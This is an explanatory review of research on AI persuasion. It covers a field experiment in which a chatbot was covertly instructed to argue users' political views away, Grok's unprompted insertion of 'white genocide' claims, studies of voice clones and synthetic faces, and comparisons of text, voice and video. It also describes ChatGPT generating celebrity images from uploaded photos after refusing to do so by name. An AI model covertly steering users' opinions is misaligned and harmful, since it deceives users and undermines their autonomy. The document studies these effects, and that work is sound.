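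Persuasion can have lasting consequences even after its effect on a person fades. In the fourth experiment, the AI and 18 canvassers tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers increased donations by about 6.5 pence per person, and the AI increased them by roughly three times as much. When participants received another £1 four and a half months later, those who had talked with the AI no longer gave detectably more than the control group, but the charity kept the first donations.

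### Eight weeks of covert argument

All of these experiments guarantee that a persuasive conversation takes place. A company that wanted to influence the users of an ordinary chatbot would have no such guarantee, because most people open it to ask about something else. A chatbot can raise a topic unprompted, but the attempt can be clumsy, as in May 2025, when Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

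Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a much subtler approach. They built a chatbot platform with web search, file uploads and a choice of two models, and emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, of whom 4,423 enrolled. New users could import a summary of their preferences from the AI product they already used. Participants spent at least four weeks getting used to the platform and earned small payments for tasks such as planning trips. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

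The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of the active users to three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot that had hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. Another 1,106 used the ordinary chatbot. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but in the final survey a different chatbot openly tried to change their minds about basic income. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

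Velez and colleagues covertly instructed the chatbot to mention basic income briefly, and add a sentence or two for or against it, if a conversation had already turned to something like jobs, money or automation. It was to do this at most once per conversation and otherwise leave the subject alone. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans hold firm views on it and because it fits naturally into everyday talk about work and money, and they expected both features to make persuasion easier.

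| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in SD | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The single conversation had about ten times the effect of the eight weeks. The covert effect is only just distinguishable from zero (95% interval 0 to 0.07 SD), and the one-point change in support for the monthly payment could easily be due to chance. Seven surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect and no sign that one was building. This is evidence against the idea that small nudges accumulate, at least over two months and at this dose.

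The platform could read replies aloud and hold hands-free spoken conversations. Velez and colleagues do not separate the results of people who used these functions, so readers cannot tell from the experiment whether voice made the covert arguments more effective.

### Why rarity is only part of the explanation

Many users never received the argument. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the covert group. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page. With these changes, the share reached 60%, but the chatbot still raised the subject in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

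The average effect of 0.034 SD therefore includes many people whom the chatbot had no chance to persuade. A standard adjustment estimates the effect on those it did reach. Not every mention counts, because the chatbot sometimes named the policy without arguing its assigned side. Among people who completed the final survey, the covert instructions raised the share who had heard at least one such argument by 51 percentage points. If the instructions could change opinions only through those conversations, then

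effect on people reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD.

This is twice the average effect but only about a fifth of the 0.36 SD from the overt conversation. If each covert argument had been as effective as the overt conversation, reaching 51% of people would have moved the whole group by 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 SD. The actual shift was less than a fifth of that, so the covert arguments were weak as well as rare.

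The shortness of the covert arguments may explain part of their weak effect, but probably not all of it. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the overt one. People who heard the covert argument heard it in an average of about 2.7 conversations, or very roughly 150 words over eight weeks. If persuasion depended only on the number of words, that should have produced an effect of about 0.25 SD, well above the observed 0.07. Word for word, a passing remark in a conversation about household bills seems to persuade less than an argument the user has stopped to consider.

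Timing also favoured the overt conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, whereas a user in the covert group might have last heard about basic income weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the adjusted covert effect was 0.14 SD, double the overall figure. That group was not random, since its members had chosen to talk about money or work at that time. If 40% of the overt effect lasted a month, as in the *Science* experiments, it would shrink from 0.36 SD to about 0.14, still twice the overall covert figure. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the first effect was so small, so nobody knows how long their overt effect lasted.

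They offer another argument against rarity as the explanation. From each person's earlier conversations, they predicted how often the chatbot would have an opportunity to persuade them. The third of users with the most predicted opportunities later averaged 1.9 persuasive conversations and the third with the fewest averaged 0.8, yet the two groups shifted by similar amounts. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if every covert conversation had the same small effect, the groups would differ by only about 0.03 SD, too little for a study of this size to detect reliably.

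Two further tests show that the models could persuade. Before the launch, both had shifted views on basic income by more than half an SD in directed conversations with online workers. Then, during the first weeks on the platform, the researchers asked everyone to discuss social media and secretly told half of the chatbots to argue that it is good for mental health, while the others gave a balanced account. The difference between the groups was 0.17 SD, five times the basic-income effect in ordinary use, even though the persuasion was equally covert. It fell to 0.10 SD three weeks later and was no longer detectable after about nine weeks. Concealment therefore does not seem to explain why the basic-income arguments were weak. The social media test differed from ordinary use in that users had come to the conversation to discuss the topic.

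### What users noticed

People in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the platform felt biased (0.12 SD) and was trying to persuade them (0.13 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 SD each). Their trust in the platform did not fall, and they sent about as many messages as everyone else. But the weekly payment gave them a reason to continue, and some might have left in a real market.

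People can notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still be persuaded. Participants rated the overt chatbot 1.55 SD higher on trying to persuade them than the control group rated a chatbot that talked about autumn, and it still changed many of their minds. Suspecting that the chatbot favours the other political side may reduce its influence more. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. The chatbot was less persuasive when a short message first warned participants that it was biased against their side. In terms of the Persuasion Knowledge Model, people may accept an open attempt to persuade them more readily than one from a source they see as an opponent.

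Velez and colleagues also used software that predicts which replies people like, and it rated the covert chatbot's replies above overtly persuasive ones in 67% of pairs. A company that pressed its case harder would probably persuade more of the users who stayed, but it would also give them worse answers to their questions.

### Limits in both directions

The trial probably made covert persuasion look more effective than it would be elsewhere, because opinions on its subject move easily and the researchers paid people to talk, then steered them towards economics. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. Survey experiments during real campaigns give this view some support. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that chatbots arguing for election candidates produced shifts of about 10 points in Canada and Poland but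 only 3.9 in the United States.

Other features of the trial may have reduced the effect. The hidden instructions were cautious, and the researchers did not use post-training, which made models much more persuasive in the *Science* experiments. A determined company could use less cautious instructions and post-training, or could feed its chatbot slanted sources. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. The trial lasted only four weeks, while someone may use an assistant for years, so it provides little evidence about users who have formed an attachment.

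The researchers invited people by email, and fewer than one in a thousand enrolled. Participants voted more often than other registered voters and were more likely to be Democrats. People who ignored the email might respond differently to a chatbot.

### What survey experiments predict about the world

Hackenburg and colleagues had already conceded in *Science* that they did not know whether people would hold long, fact-filled political discussions without being paid. Felix Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, sees this as the central issue. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting anyone's attention the hard part. In an earlier article, *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, he dismisses the prospect of AI swinging elections by mass persuasion as not "even close" and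 warns instead of a slow loss of trust in institutions.

Simon cites a calculation that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional campaign methods, including the cost of reaching people. Although the model produces arguments almost for free, it cuts the total by only a quarter to a half, presumably because a campaign still has to pay to get voters' attention.

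The companies that run popular chatbots already have people's attention, but people rarely use the chatbots to discuss politics. An Anthropic analysis cited by Velez and colleagues found that in one week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a recommendation on how to vote. On the researchers' own platform, about 0.7% of conversations were about that autumn's midterm elections. People who do raise politics are likely to be the most engaged, and their views are usually the hardest to change.

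The main reply, which Velez and colleagues make themselves, is that small effects could matter in a close election. If a covert campaign reached users who made up 30% of an electorate and moved 1% of them from one candidate to the other, it would shift 0.3% of all votes and change the margin by 0.6 percentage points, enough to reverse a very close result. But the uncertainty range around the estimate of one percentage point includes zero, and the estimate comes from a topic chosen because opinions on it move easily. A campaign large enough to matter would also leave traces in the chatbot's answers, which outside auditors could look for.

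Exposure may also grow as people take more of their daily questions to chatbots, including questions about how to vote. The newer features affect exposure more directly than they affect the persuasiveness of any single argument. The chatbot in the field experiment had to wait for a suitable subject, and it mentioned basic income only about twice per user on average in eight weeks. An assistant that can start conversations does not have to wait, although Grok's example suggests that users will notice if it changes the subject too abruptly. Commercial persuasion depends less on this ability because people often ask assistants what to buy. Someone who asks for travel insurance, for example, has already provided the kind of opening that Velez and colleagues struggled to create.

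## Perception experiments on synthetic voices and faces

Almost everyone in those experiments read the chatbot's messages. A voice or a face makes an impression before any argument begins, and psychologists can measure that impression quickly. They play people a recorded sentence or show them a photograph, then ask them to rate the person, for example on how trustworthy they seem from 0 to 100, or to judge whether the voice or face is real or synthetic. The participants don't have a conversation, and nobody asks them to buy or believe anything.

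People's ability to tell synthetic voices and faces from real ones matters when a fraudster clones a relative's voice or puts an invented face on a dating profile. It hardly matters in ChatGPT's voice mode, because users already know that the voice is synthetic. Trust ratings measure first impressions, which could matter in both situations.

### Sensitivity and bias

The share of correct verdicts is a poor guide on its own, because it mixes the ability to notice a difference with the habit of giving one answer. Someone who calls every voice real gets all the real ones right and misses every fake. Psychologists therefore calculate two numbers. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a person tells real from synthetic, with 0 for guessing. Response bias, written c, measures how readily the person answers "real". The formulas are

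d′ = z(share of real voices judged real) − z(share of synthetic voices judged real)

c = −½ × [z(share of real voices judged real) + z(share of synthetic voices judged real)]

where z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 69% about 0.5 and 84% about 1. A negative c means a bias towards "real", although some researchers set up the calculation the other way round, which flips the sign.

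Suppose two people each hear 100 real voices and 100 synthetic ones, and both have a sensitivity of 1.

| | No bias (c = 0) | Bias towards "real" (c = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Real voices judged real | 69 | 84 |
| Synthetic voices judged real | 31 | 50 |
| Synthetic voices caught | 69 | 50 |
| Correct verdicts overall | 69% | 67% |

The second listener hears the difference just as well but misses 50 fakes instead of 31. The overall score drops by only two points, so it reflects little of the increase in missed fakes.

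In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025), ordinary participants without training caught only about 30% of the synthetic faces. Their sensitivity, a measure of how well they could tell synthetic faces from real ones, was about −0.5. A value below zero means that they judged synthetic faces real more often than photographs of real faces, a result researchers call hyperrealism. They also leaned towards answering "real", but this bias explains only part of the failure. With the same sensitivity and no bias, they would still have caught only about 40%.

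### Synthetic voices

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, looked for the same effect in speech. They took recordings of 40 people reading a sentence each and used ElevenLabs software to clone each speaker's voice from about four minutes of audio. They also generated 40 generic voices that matched the speakers only in gender, accent and rough age. Of three groups of 50 listeners, one heard the human and generic voices, one heard the human voices and the clones, and one heard all three kinds.

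The third group judged 72% of the human voices, 70% of the clones and 39% of the generic voices to be human. Clones therefore sounded as real as people, but not more real. Sensitivity to the difference between clones and humans was 0.13, at which an unbiased listener would be right about 53% of the time. A few clones scored higher for realness than the speakers they copied, but this may be chance, because each voice spoke only one sentence.

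Listeners' judgments also depended on which other voices they heard. They judged 81% of the human recordings to be human when the AI voices were generic, but only 62% of the same recordings when the AI voices were clones. Lavan and colleagues suspect that the clones made people second-guess themselves. If so, good clones could also make people doubt genuine callers.

The first two groups rated how trustworthy and dominant each voice sounded before they learned that any were synthetic.

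| Average rating, 0 to 100 | Human voices | AI voices |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance, generic AI voices | 40.4 | 58.1 |
| Dominance, clones | 44.0 | 49.4 |
| Trustworthiness, generic AI voices | 53.8 | 57.9 |
| Trustworthiness, clones | 57.1 | 58.9 |

Both kinds of AI voice sounded more dominant than the human ones. The generic voices, which were the easiest to recognise as artificial, also sounded more trustworthy, while the small difference for clones could be due to chance. Lavan and colleagues see a benefit in this, because designers might keep an assistant audibly artificial without making it less appealing. It also means that a company would not have to pass its assistant off as human to make it sound trustworthy.

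It is less clear how far these ratings apply to AI voices in general. The human speakers came from a research database and were 23 years old on average, and the researchers had edited breaths and hesitations out of all the recordings. Companies use generic AI voices of this kind for advertisements and audiobooks, and a trained human narrator might also have scored higher than the research volunteers. A dominant voice may suggest authority, but it may also put people off if it sounds pushy.

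Lavan and colleagues collected their data in October 2024. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, later played the same human recordings and clones to 172 people aged 18 to 30, who classified 54% correctly. Both studies therefore tested 2024 software reading single sentences, and more recent clones are presumably at least as hard to detect from a short clip. A live call differs because the listener has more time and can ask questions, while a full-duplex system can interrupt or say "mhmm" as a person would.

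### Voices that resemble the listener's own

Rosenberg's warning about avatars given the user's features also applies to sound. In *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices*, Jaggy, Schwan and Meyerhoff (2025) had German participants record five sentences. Speaker-recognition software turned each participant's recordings into a voiceprint, a list of 256 numbers that describes a voice, and compared it with the voiceprints of strangers of the same gender. Ninety-three participants then each rated about 100 of these strangers.

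People tended to rate strangers as more likeable and trustworthy the more similar the strangers' voices were to their own. The correlation was typically about 0.15 for both ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so similarity only weakly predicts how someone will rate any particular voice. Averaged over many voices, though, ratings were about a tenth of the rating scale higher for the most similar voices than for the least similar.

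These were recordings of real people from before the current cloning tools, and nobody altered a voice to make it more similar. The strangers who sounded most like a participant may also have shared that person's accent or age. In another experiment, Jaggy and colleagues asked people how much each stranger sounded like them, and the answers barely followed the software's measure (a correlation of 0.11). Similarity may work without people noticing, which would make it useful for covert persuasion. Alternatively, the software may have picked up on something other than what listeners hear as similarity, such as recording quality.

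The University of Cincinnati's *UC research* (2026) summarises marketing researcher Kimberly Hyun's work on vocal similarity where money is at stake. In the observational part of this work, Hyun measured timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch and volume, in more than 7,000 pitches from the television programme *Shark Tank*, and found that entrepreneurs did better with investors who sounded like them. In a separate set of more than 2,000 campaigns on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, speakers whose voices were close to the average for their target audience raised more money. Neither result isolates the effect of the voice. For example, an investor and an entrepreneur who sound alike may also have the same gender or come from the same region.

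Hyun's four experiments are better evidence on that point. Participants trusted speakers in advertisements more when the voices were similar or familiar. The university reports the direction of this effect but not its size, so it is hard to say whether an advertiser would find it worth pursuing. The Kickstarter result is also hard to reconcile with Jaggy and colleagues' finding that average voices were no more likeable than distinctive ones and barely more trustworthy.

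An assistant that shifted its voice towards the user's would be a more direct test and would not be hard to build. Jaggy and colleagues note that a few seconds of speech are now enough to clone a voice, and anyone who talks to an assistant supplies far more than that.

### When synthetic faces seem more real than photographs

The claims that synthetic faces look more trustworthy and more real than photographs come mainly from two papers. Nightingale and Farid (2022) tested 315 people on real faces and faces generated by StyleGAN2. Participants classified 48.2% correctly, about what they would get by guessing. Another 223 people rated the synthetic faces 7.7% more trustworthy on average than the real ones, according to the account in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026). That is about a third of a point on the seven-point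 scale the raters used.

In a 2023 study by Miller and colleagues, 124 participants judged white AI faces to be real more often than photographs of white people, an effect called hyperrealism (Biometric Update, *Study finds people believe AI-generated faces are real, especially white ones*).

StyleGAN2 is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two programs trained against each other, one to produce faces and one to tell them from photographs. The training favours features near the average of the photographs, and average faces look familiar. Miller and colleagues proposed that people mistake this familiarity for a sign that the face is real. White faces may have been the most convincing because they were the most common in the training photographs. Gray and colleagues used the next version, StyleGAN3, and think its greater realism explains why their participants did even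 worse than people in earlier studies.

Newer generators have given mixed results. Ivory and colleagues showed participants 20 photographs and 20 synthetic faces from Adobe Firefly, for 2.75 seconds each. Firefly is a diffusion model, which makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Participants classified 65% of the faces correctly and judged the photographs real much more often than the synthetic faces. Sulimani and colleagues also found 65% accuracy when they tested 54 people with white faces from the website Generated Photos. But in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (2025), Kramer, Jones and colleagues used ChatGPT and the diffusion model DALL·E to invent new people, and their 110 participants showed strong hyperrealism.

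| Synthetic faces | Photographs judged real | Synthetic faces judged real |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe Firefly, several ethnic groups | 74% | 43% |
| Generated Photos, white faces only | 65% | 35% |
| ChatGPT with DALL·E, several ethnic groups | 62% | 80% |

Ivory and colleagues suggest two reasons why they found no hyperrealism. Diffusion models may produce more distinctive faces than GANs do, and participants in their study rated the synthetic faces as slightly more likely to stand out in a crowd. Their set also included Black, East Asian and South Asian faces, whereas Miller and colleagues had tested only white ones. Either reason might explain why their result differs from that of Miller and colleagues, but neither fits the results for the ChatGPT faces, which came from a diffusion model and were just as diverse. The results for the white faces from Generated Photos also count against the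 second reason, although Sulimani and colleagues had cropped those faces and removed the colour, which may have changed how people judged them.

Some of the difference may come from how the researchers prepared the images and the participants. Kramer and colleagues had ChatGPT copy the background, lighting and expression of a particular photograph, then adjusted the colour and blur of the result to match, which removed clues that might have given the synthetic faces away. Ivory and colleagues showed people labelled examples and gave them practice with feedback before the test. When Gray and colleagues gave ordinary participants about five minutes of similar training, the hyperrealism disappeared, though they still did no better than guessing. Hyperrealism therefore seems to depend on which images people see and how much warning they have had, and a new generator will not necessarily produce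 it.

Trust does not depend only on realism. *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy* (2026), by McGuire and colleagues, found diffusion faces less photorealistic than the older GAN faces. People nevertheless trusted AI faces more than real ones, according to the title of Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers*. Ivory and colleagues took their Firefly faces from this project. Listeners could often tell that the generic voices tested by Lavan and colleagues were artificial, but still rated them as more trustworthy. Attractiveness may partly explain the result for faces. Participants in the experiment by Sulimani and colleagues rated the synthetic faces 4.6 out of 7 for attractiveness on average and the real ones 3.6, a much larger gap than the one in trust that Nightingale and Farid found.

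### Skill and confidence

Because the same people judged both faces and voices, Ivory and colleagues could test whether those who were better at detecting synthetic faces were also better at detecting synthetic voices. They found no significant link, and performance on faces accounted for only about 2% of the variation in performance on voices. They conclude that police forces and courts should not assume that an expert in fake images can also recognise fake speech.

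The practical advice is sound, but the evidence that the skills are separate is weak, because the voice test measured individual skill poorly. If everyone had the same 54% chance of judging any clip correctly, luck alone would spread their scores over 40 clips with a standard deviation of

√(0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.08, or 8 percentage points.

The actual spread was about 9 points, so most of the difference between good and bad voice scores was luck, which skill with faces cannot predict. A connection between the two skills might show up in a longer or easier voice test.

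Participants were about as confident in judging voices (3.8 out of 5) as faces (3.7), although they were far less accurate with voices. They tended to be more confident when they were right about a face, but their confidence about voices was unrelated to their accuracy. People may be overconfident about faces as well. ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) describes an experiment with 125 people, 36 of them "super-recognisers" with exceptional memory for faces, and warns that most people's belief in their ability to spot AI faces is out of date.

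In most of these experiments, people leaned towards answering "real" even though the researchers had told them to expect fakes. This fits truth-default theory, and Ivory and colleagues think this bias is probably stronger outside the laboratory, where nobody warns them.

### Faces that people already know

Unlike an invented face, a synthetic picture of a film star has to resemble a particular person, so fans might notice mistakes. Kramer and colleagues tested this with pictures of 100 celebrities. ChatGPT refused to draw them by name, but it usually produced a new picture when the researchers uploaded a photograph without saying who it showed.

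The 115 participants classified 52% of the pictures correctly, no better than guessing. Knowing a celebrity's face well made them better at accepting genuine photographs, with estimated accuracy rising from 59% for the least familiar faces to 79% for the most familiar. But familiarity did not help them catch fakes, and their accuracy on synthetic pictures fell slightly, from 34% to 29%. Kramer and colleagues suggest that people who have seen a face many times learn to tolerate variation in how it looks, and that a good fake falls within that range.

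Comparison with real photographs helped participants more than memory did. In another experiment, participants saw each picture between two photographs of the same celebrity that were labelled as real. They caught 56% of the synthetic pictures, up from 32%, but also rejected more of the genuine ones. When the researchers removed the labels, so that any one of the three pictures might be synthetic, participants had four possible answers and picked out the fake only about a third of the time.

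All of these pictures were still. Kramer and colleagues note that people are usually better at detecting synthetic video than synthetic photographs, perhaps because they can also check the sound and whether the lips match it. Familiarity might help more with video, since a friend's way of talking is hard to judge from one picture. It may also help with speech. Lavan and colleagues used only strangers' voices and expect a clone to be less convincing to someone who knows the speaker well.

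### From a first impression to a decision

In a trust rating, people judge a stranger after a few seconds, with nothing at stake. Such ratings are most informative about decisions that people make equally quickly, such as whether to stay on the line with an unknown caller or accept a request from an unfamiliar profile. Lavan and colleagues cite research on human voices that links first impressions to investments and votes. A company could also use trust ratings to choose among hundreds of voices before it releases an assistant, and even a small gain in trust is useful to the company if the assistant talks to millions of people.

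The ratings are a much weaker guide to what happens in a real conversation. The holidaymaker considering travel insurance will hear what the policy covers, and may remember whether the assistant's last recommendation was any good. In the text experiments, the amount of information seemed to matter a great deal, and a pleasant voice adds none. Nobody has established how many extra policies an assistant would sell if its voice scored 58 for trustworthiness instead of 54. Differences between voices may also be more noticeable to people who rate 80 of them in a row in a laboratory than to a user who hears the same assistant every day.

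People's beliefs about whether a face is real may matter more than whether it is. Sulimani and colleagues mention a study in which participants conformed more to faces they believed were real, whether or not the faces were. If the same holds in conversation, telling users that an avatar is synthetic should weaken its social influence even when its appearance stays the same.

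## Experiments that compare text, voice and video

To test whether a voice or a face makes AI more persuasive, researchers have to give people the same content in different forms and measure what they then believe or do. This is straightforward with a fixed message, because the script stays the same whether people read it, hear it or watch an avatar deliver it. It is harder in a live conversation, where the form also affects how much the AI can say and what the user tells it. Live experiments are scarcer, and most either lack a text version or have too few participants to compare text with speech.

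### Live conversations

In May and June 2025, a team from Brigham Young University and Purdue University recruited about 4,300 US adults to take phone calls from an AI (Dolan, 2026, *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*). Participants first answered three questions about government spending on national defence and three about aid to the poor. The researchers then assigned half of them to discuss defence and half to discuss aid, with a male or female voice chosen at random.

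Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), an article in a Russian online newspaper, describes the calls, which lasted two to three minutes. GPT-4o wrote the replies, and one of 14 synthetic voices read them aloud. The AI asked for the person's view and then gave several arguments for the opposite one. Participants knew beforehand that they would be talking with an AI, but the AI did not repeat this during the call.

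On average, people moved towards the AI's side, more on defence than on aid. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive. The same instructions produced the arguments for both, whereas male and female human callers usually also differ in how they argue. *The Sound of Persuasion*, the researchers' own summary, reports an exception: female voices persuaded less when they took positions that clash with gender stereotypes, but male voices did not. The summary describes this as a small effect from an exploratory analysis that needs further testing.

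The experiment cannot show what a voice adds to text. All 4,300 participants took part in phone conversations, and neither the summary nor the news reports mention a text version or a group that received no call. People who discussed aid could serve as a control group for opinions on defence, since everyone had rated both issues beforehand, but that comparison would measure the effect of the whole call, including the arguments. The result suggests that one obvious feature of a voice matters little when the voice is delivering arguments. The phone study did not test other features that might matter more, such as the resemblance to the listener's own voice in the University of Cincinnati research.

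*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) had a clearer control group but again no text version. The researchers asked 616 people in the UK to place their view of feminism on a scale from 0 (it has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far). Most participants then spoke for about ten minutes with GPT-4o, which they could interrupt. The researchers told the model to hold one of these two positions or gave it none, and never told it to persuade. The control group recorded a short statement of their own views instead.

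Compared with the control group, people who talked with the "not far enough" AI moved 0.96 points towards its position, and people who talked with the "too far" AI moved 0.38 points towards its position. The AI without an assigned position moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough". Relative to that AI, the two instructions had similar effects (0.59 and 0.75 points), so much of the apparent difference between them may come from the model's own leaning or from what people feel comfortable saying about feminism.

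On a 0–100 scale, the larger shift would be 9.6 points, close to the average of 9.4 in the text experiments in *Science*. The two speakers together produced only about 1,310 words, about as many as the text AI in the contest with human debaters would have written in four or five replies. A voice could therefore make up for the lower word count, but the topics, instructions and participants all differed, and the smaller shift of 3.8 points would support the opposite conclusion.

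The transcripts give some evidence that information also accounts for much of AI's persuasive effect in speech. The "not far enough" AI introduced new facts or examples in 98% of its conversations, compared with 88% for the "too far" AI. It also addressed the stated reasons of 83% of the people who disagreed with it. The "too far" AI did so for only 25% and otherwise tended to hedge or change the subject. Frantzi and colleagues used another language model to code the transcripts. They did not vary these techniques experimentally, so the more persuasive AI may have differed in other ways too.

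### Two small studies with both text and voice

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 in text and audio. Participants rated a claim such as "Social media are making people stupid" from 0 to 100, then again after each of the AI's four turns. The 24 people in the audio group shifted significantly more than a control group that discussed an unrelated topic (p = 0.002), and so did the 32 people who argued about similar claims in writing. The audio group could also read the arguments in an on-screen transcript.

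Moore and colleagues report no test of audio against text, and a test would have had little chance of finding a difference. The margin of error for a comparison of groups this small is about

1.96 × √(1/24 + 1/32) ≈ 0.53 SD.

In the eight-week field experiment, the overt conversation about basic income had an effect of 0.36 SD. If text had an effect of that size here, audio could have doubled it or removed it without a statistically significant difference. Based on the reported totals, the control group also seems to have had only nine people.

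*Future You* (Albrecht, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compares text, voice and video directly. In the experiment, 92 people talked with an AI for seven minutes. Three groups talked with a version of themselves several decades older, in the form of a text chatbot, a voice, or a photorealistic avatar with the participant's face, aged. A fourth group talked with a neutral voice chatbot. The main outcome was future self-continuity, or how connected people feel to the person they will become. Earlier research has linked it to saving money and to better health.

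All three future selves strengthened this connection compared with the neutral chatbot, with no significant differences among them. Participants could also imagine their future more vividly, with an estimated gain of 1.08 for the avatar, 0.88 for the voice and 0.86 for text. Albrecht and colleagues conclude that the effects do not depend on the form and that designers can choose whichever is cheapest or most accessible.

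Groups of about 23 people are too small to support that conclusion, because the margin of error for comparing any two groups is almost 0.6 SD. The experiment is better evidence that a personalised conversation can work in writing. It also measured how connected participants felt immediately afterwards, but not whether they saved more money.

Whether people used text, voice or an avatar seemed to affect what they talked about. Career concerns made up 52.6% of the themes in text conversations, while voice and avatar users talked more often about the meaning and direction of their lives. If this holds elsewhere, a talking assistant might gain influence by getting people to discuss more personal subjects, even if its arguments are no more convincing when spoken.

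Frantzi and colleagues say few studies directly compare text and voice agents. They cite one by Voorveld and colleagues (2025), who found that matching intonation to the structure of the information improved people's attitude to a brand. Experiments that convert a text model's replies to speech with a flat synthesiser may therefore understate the effect of a voice with better intonation.

The phone study and the small audio study also did not test Rosenberg's argument about feedback from tone and expression, because the AI in both studies received only a transcript of the user's words.

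### Fixed messages

The main benchmark for recorded video predates current AI tools. In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) showed 7,609 Americans political messages as short videos or detailed transcripts, and compared both with a control condition. People were more likely to believe that an event had happened when they watched it than when they read about it. But video was only slightly better than text at changing their attitudes or what they intended to do.

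The two results are compatible because footage is evidence that an event happened, whereas putting an argument on video does not make it stronger. A clip of a flooded hotel may convince the holidaymaker that the flood happened, but it does little to show that a particular insurance policy is worth $60. This suggests that AI-fabricated footage is a greater concern than an AI avatar reading out an argument, because footage can create a false belief about what happened, while the avatar's face is not evidence for what it says.

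*Let's Get Reel* (2026) tested AI-generated video more directly. In a preregistered survey experiment on foreign policy, participants received a scenario as an AI video, a long text with AI-generated images, a plain long text or a short text. The video's effects were statistically indistinguishable from those of the plain long text and slightly weaker than those of the text with images, although the researchers had expected the video to produce the strongest emotions and the largest changes in policy preferences. All three long versions did better than the short text on every measure except attentiveness. Adding detail therefore helped more than adding motion and sound, which again suggests that information matters more.

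Interactive text may even be more persuasive than polished advertising. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 participants, in which language models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, which are usually short videos. This shows that an AI can persuade people effectively without a face, but not that text is the better medium, since the models and the advertisements also differed in content.

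Personalised avatars have done better at getting clicks, which advertisers often want more than a change of opinion. In *AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal. Are Consumers Buying It?*, Zaino describes a field experiment by the marketing researchers Madhav Kumar and Anuj Kapoor with more than 21,000 consumers. An Indian online retailer of eco-friendly products sent them advertisements through WhatsApp. One group received a video in which an AI avatar spoke a script customised to the recipient, a second received a personalised image with text, and a third received a video that was not personalised.

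Click-through rates for the avatar videos were 9.4% higher than for the images and 6.5% higher than for the generic videos. Zaino's wording could mean either relative increases or percentage points. If 10% of people clicked on the image, the rate for the avatar video would be about 10.9% with a relative increase and 19.4% with an increase in percentage points.

The comparison also changed several things at once. Unlike the image, the avatar had a voice, a face and movement, and unlike the generic video, it was personalised. The generic video beat the personalised image by only about 3% or 3 points, depending on the reading, which suggests that video and personalisation worked better together than either did alone. However, the experiment had no personalised video of a human presenter, so it cannot show whether the AI avatar itself helped. Clicks also don't show whether people would buy, since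 someone might open a video out of curiosity about why a stranger on WhatsApp is saying their name.

### Avatars in place of doctors and presenters

Three recent health studies instead tested whether an avatar persuades as well as a human. Their results show how people judge an artificial face, but not whether adding a face to text makes it more persuasive.

Wang, Wu and Ni (2026), in *The detachment of responsibility*, tested messages about pancreatic cancer screening on 211 people in China. The speaker was either a human or that person's digital avatar, and appeared as either a doctor or a blogger. People who received the message from the avatar were less willing to follow its advice. They also thought the avatar less able to take responsibility for what it said, especially when it represented a doctor, and Wang and colleagues argue that this is why they were less willing. A doctor who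 gives bad advice can face consequences, but people may not know whom to blame when the bad advice comes from an avatar. The explanation is plausible, although the researchers measured perceived responsibility and did not vary it separately.

Benadof, Cabezas and Schwartz (2026), in *Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions*, reached a more favourable result. They asked 650 US adults to imagine having dental implant surgery, then showed them a video of recovery instructions. The presenter was a woman, a realistic avatar or a cartoon-like avatar, and all three used the same script. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their likelihood of following the instructions at an average of 6.52 for the woman, 6.53 for the realistic avatar and 6.27 for the cartoon. The presenter made no significant difference to how well they understood the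 instructions.

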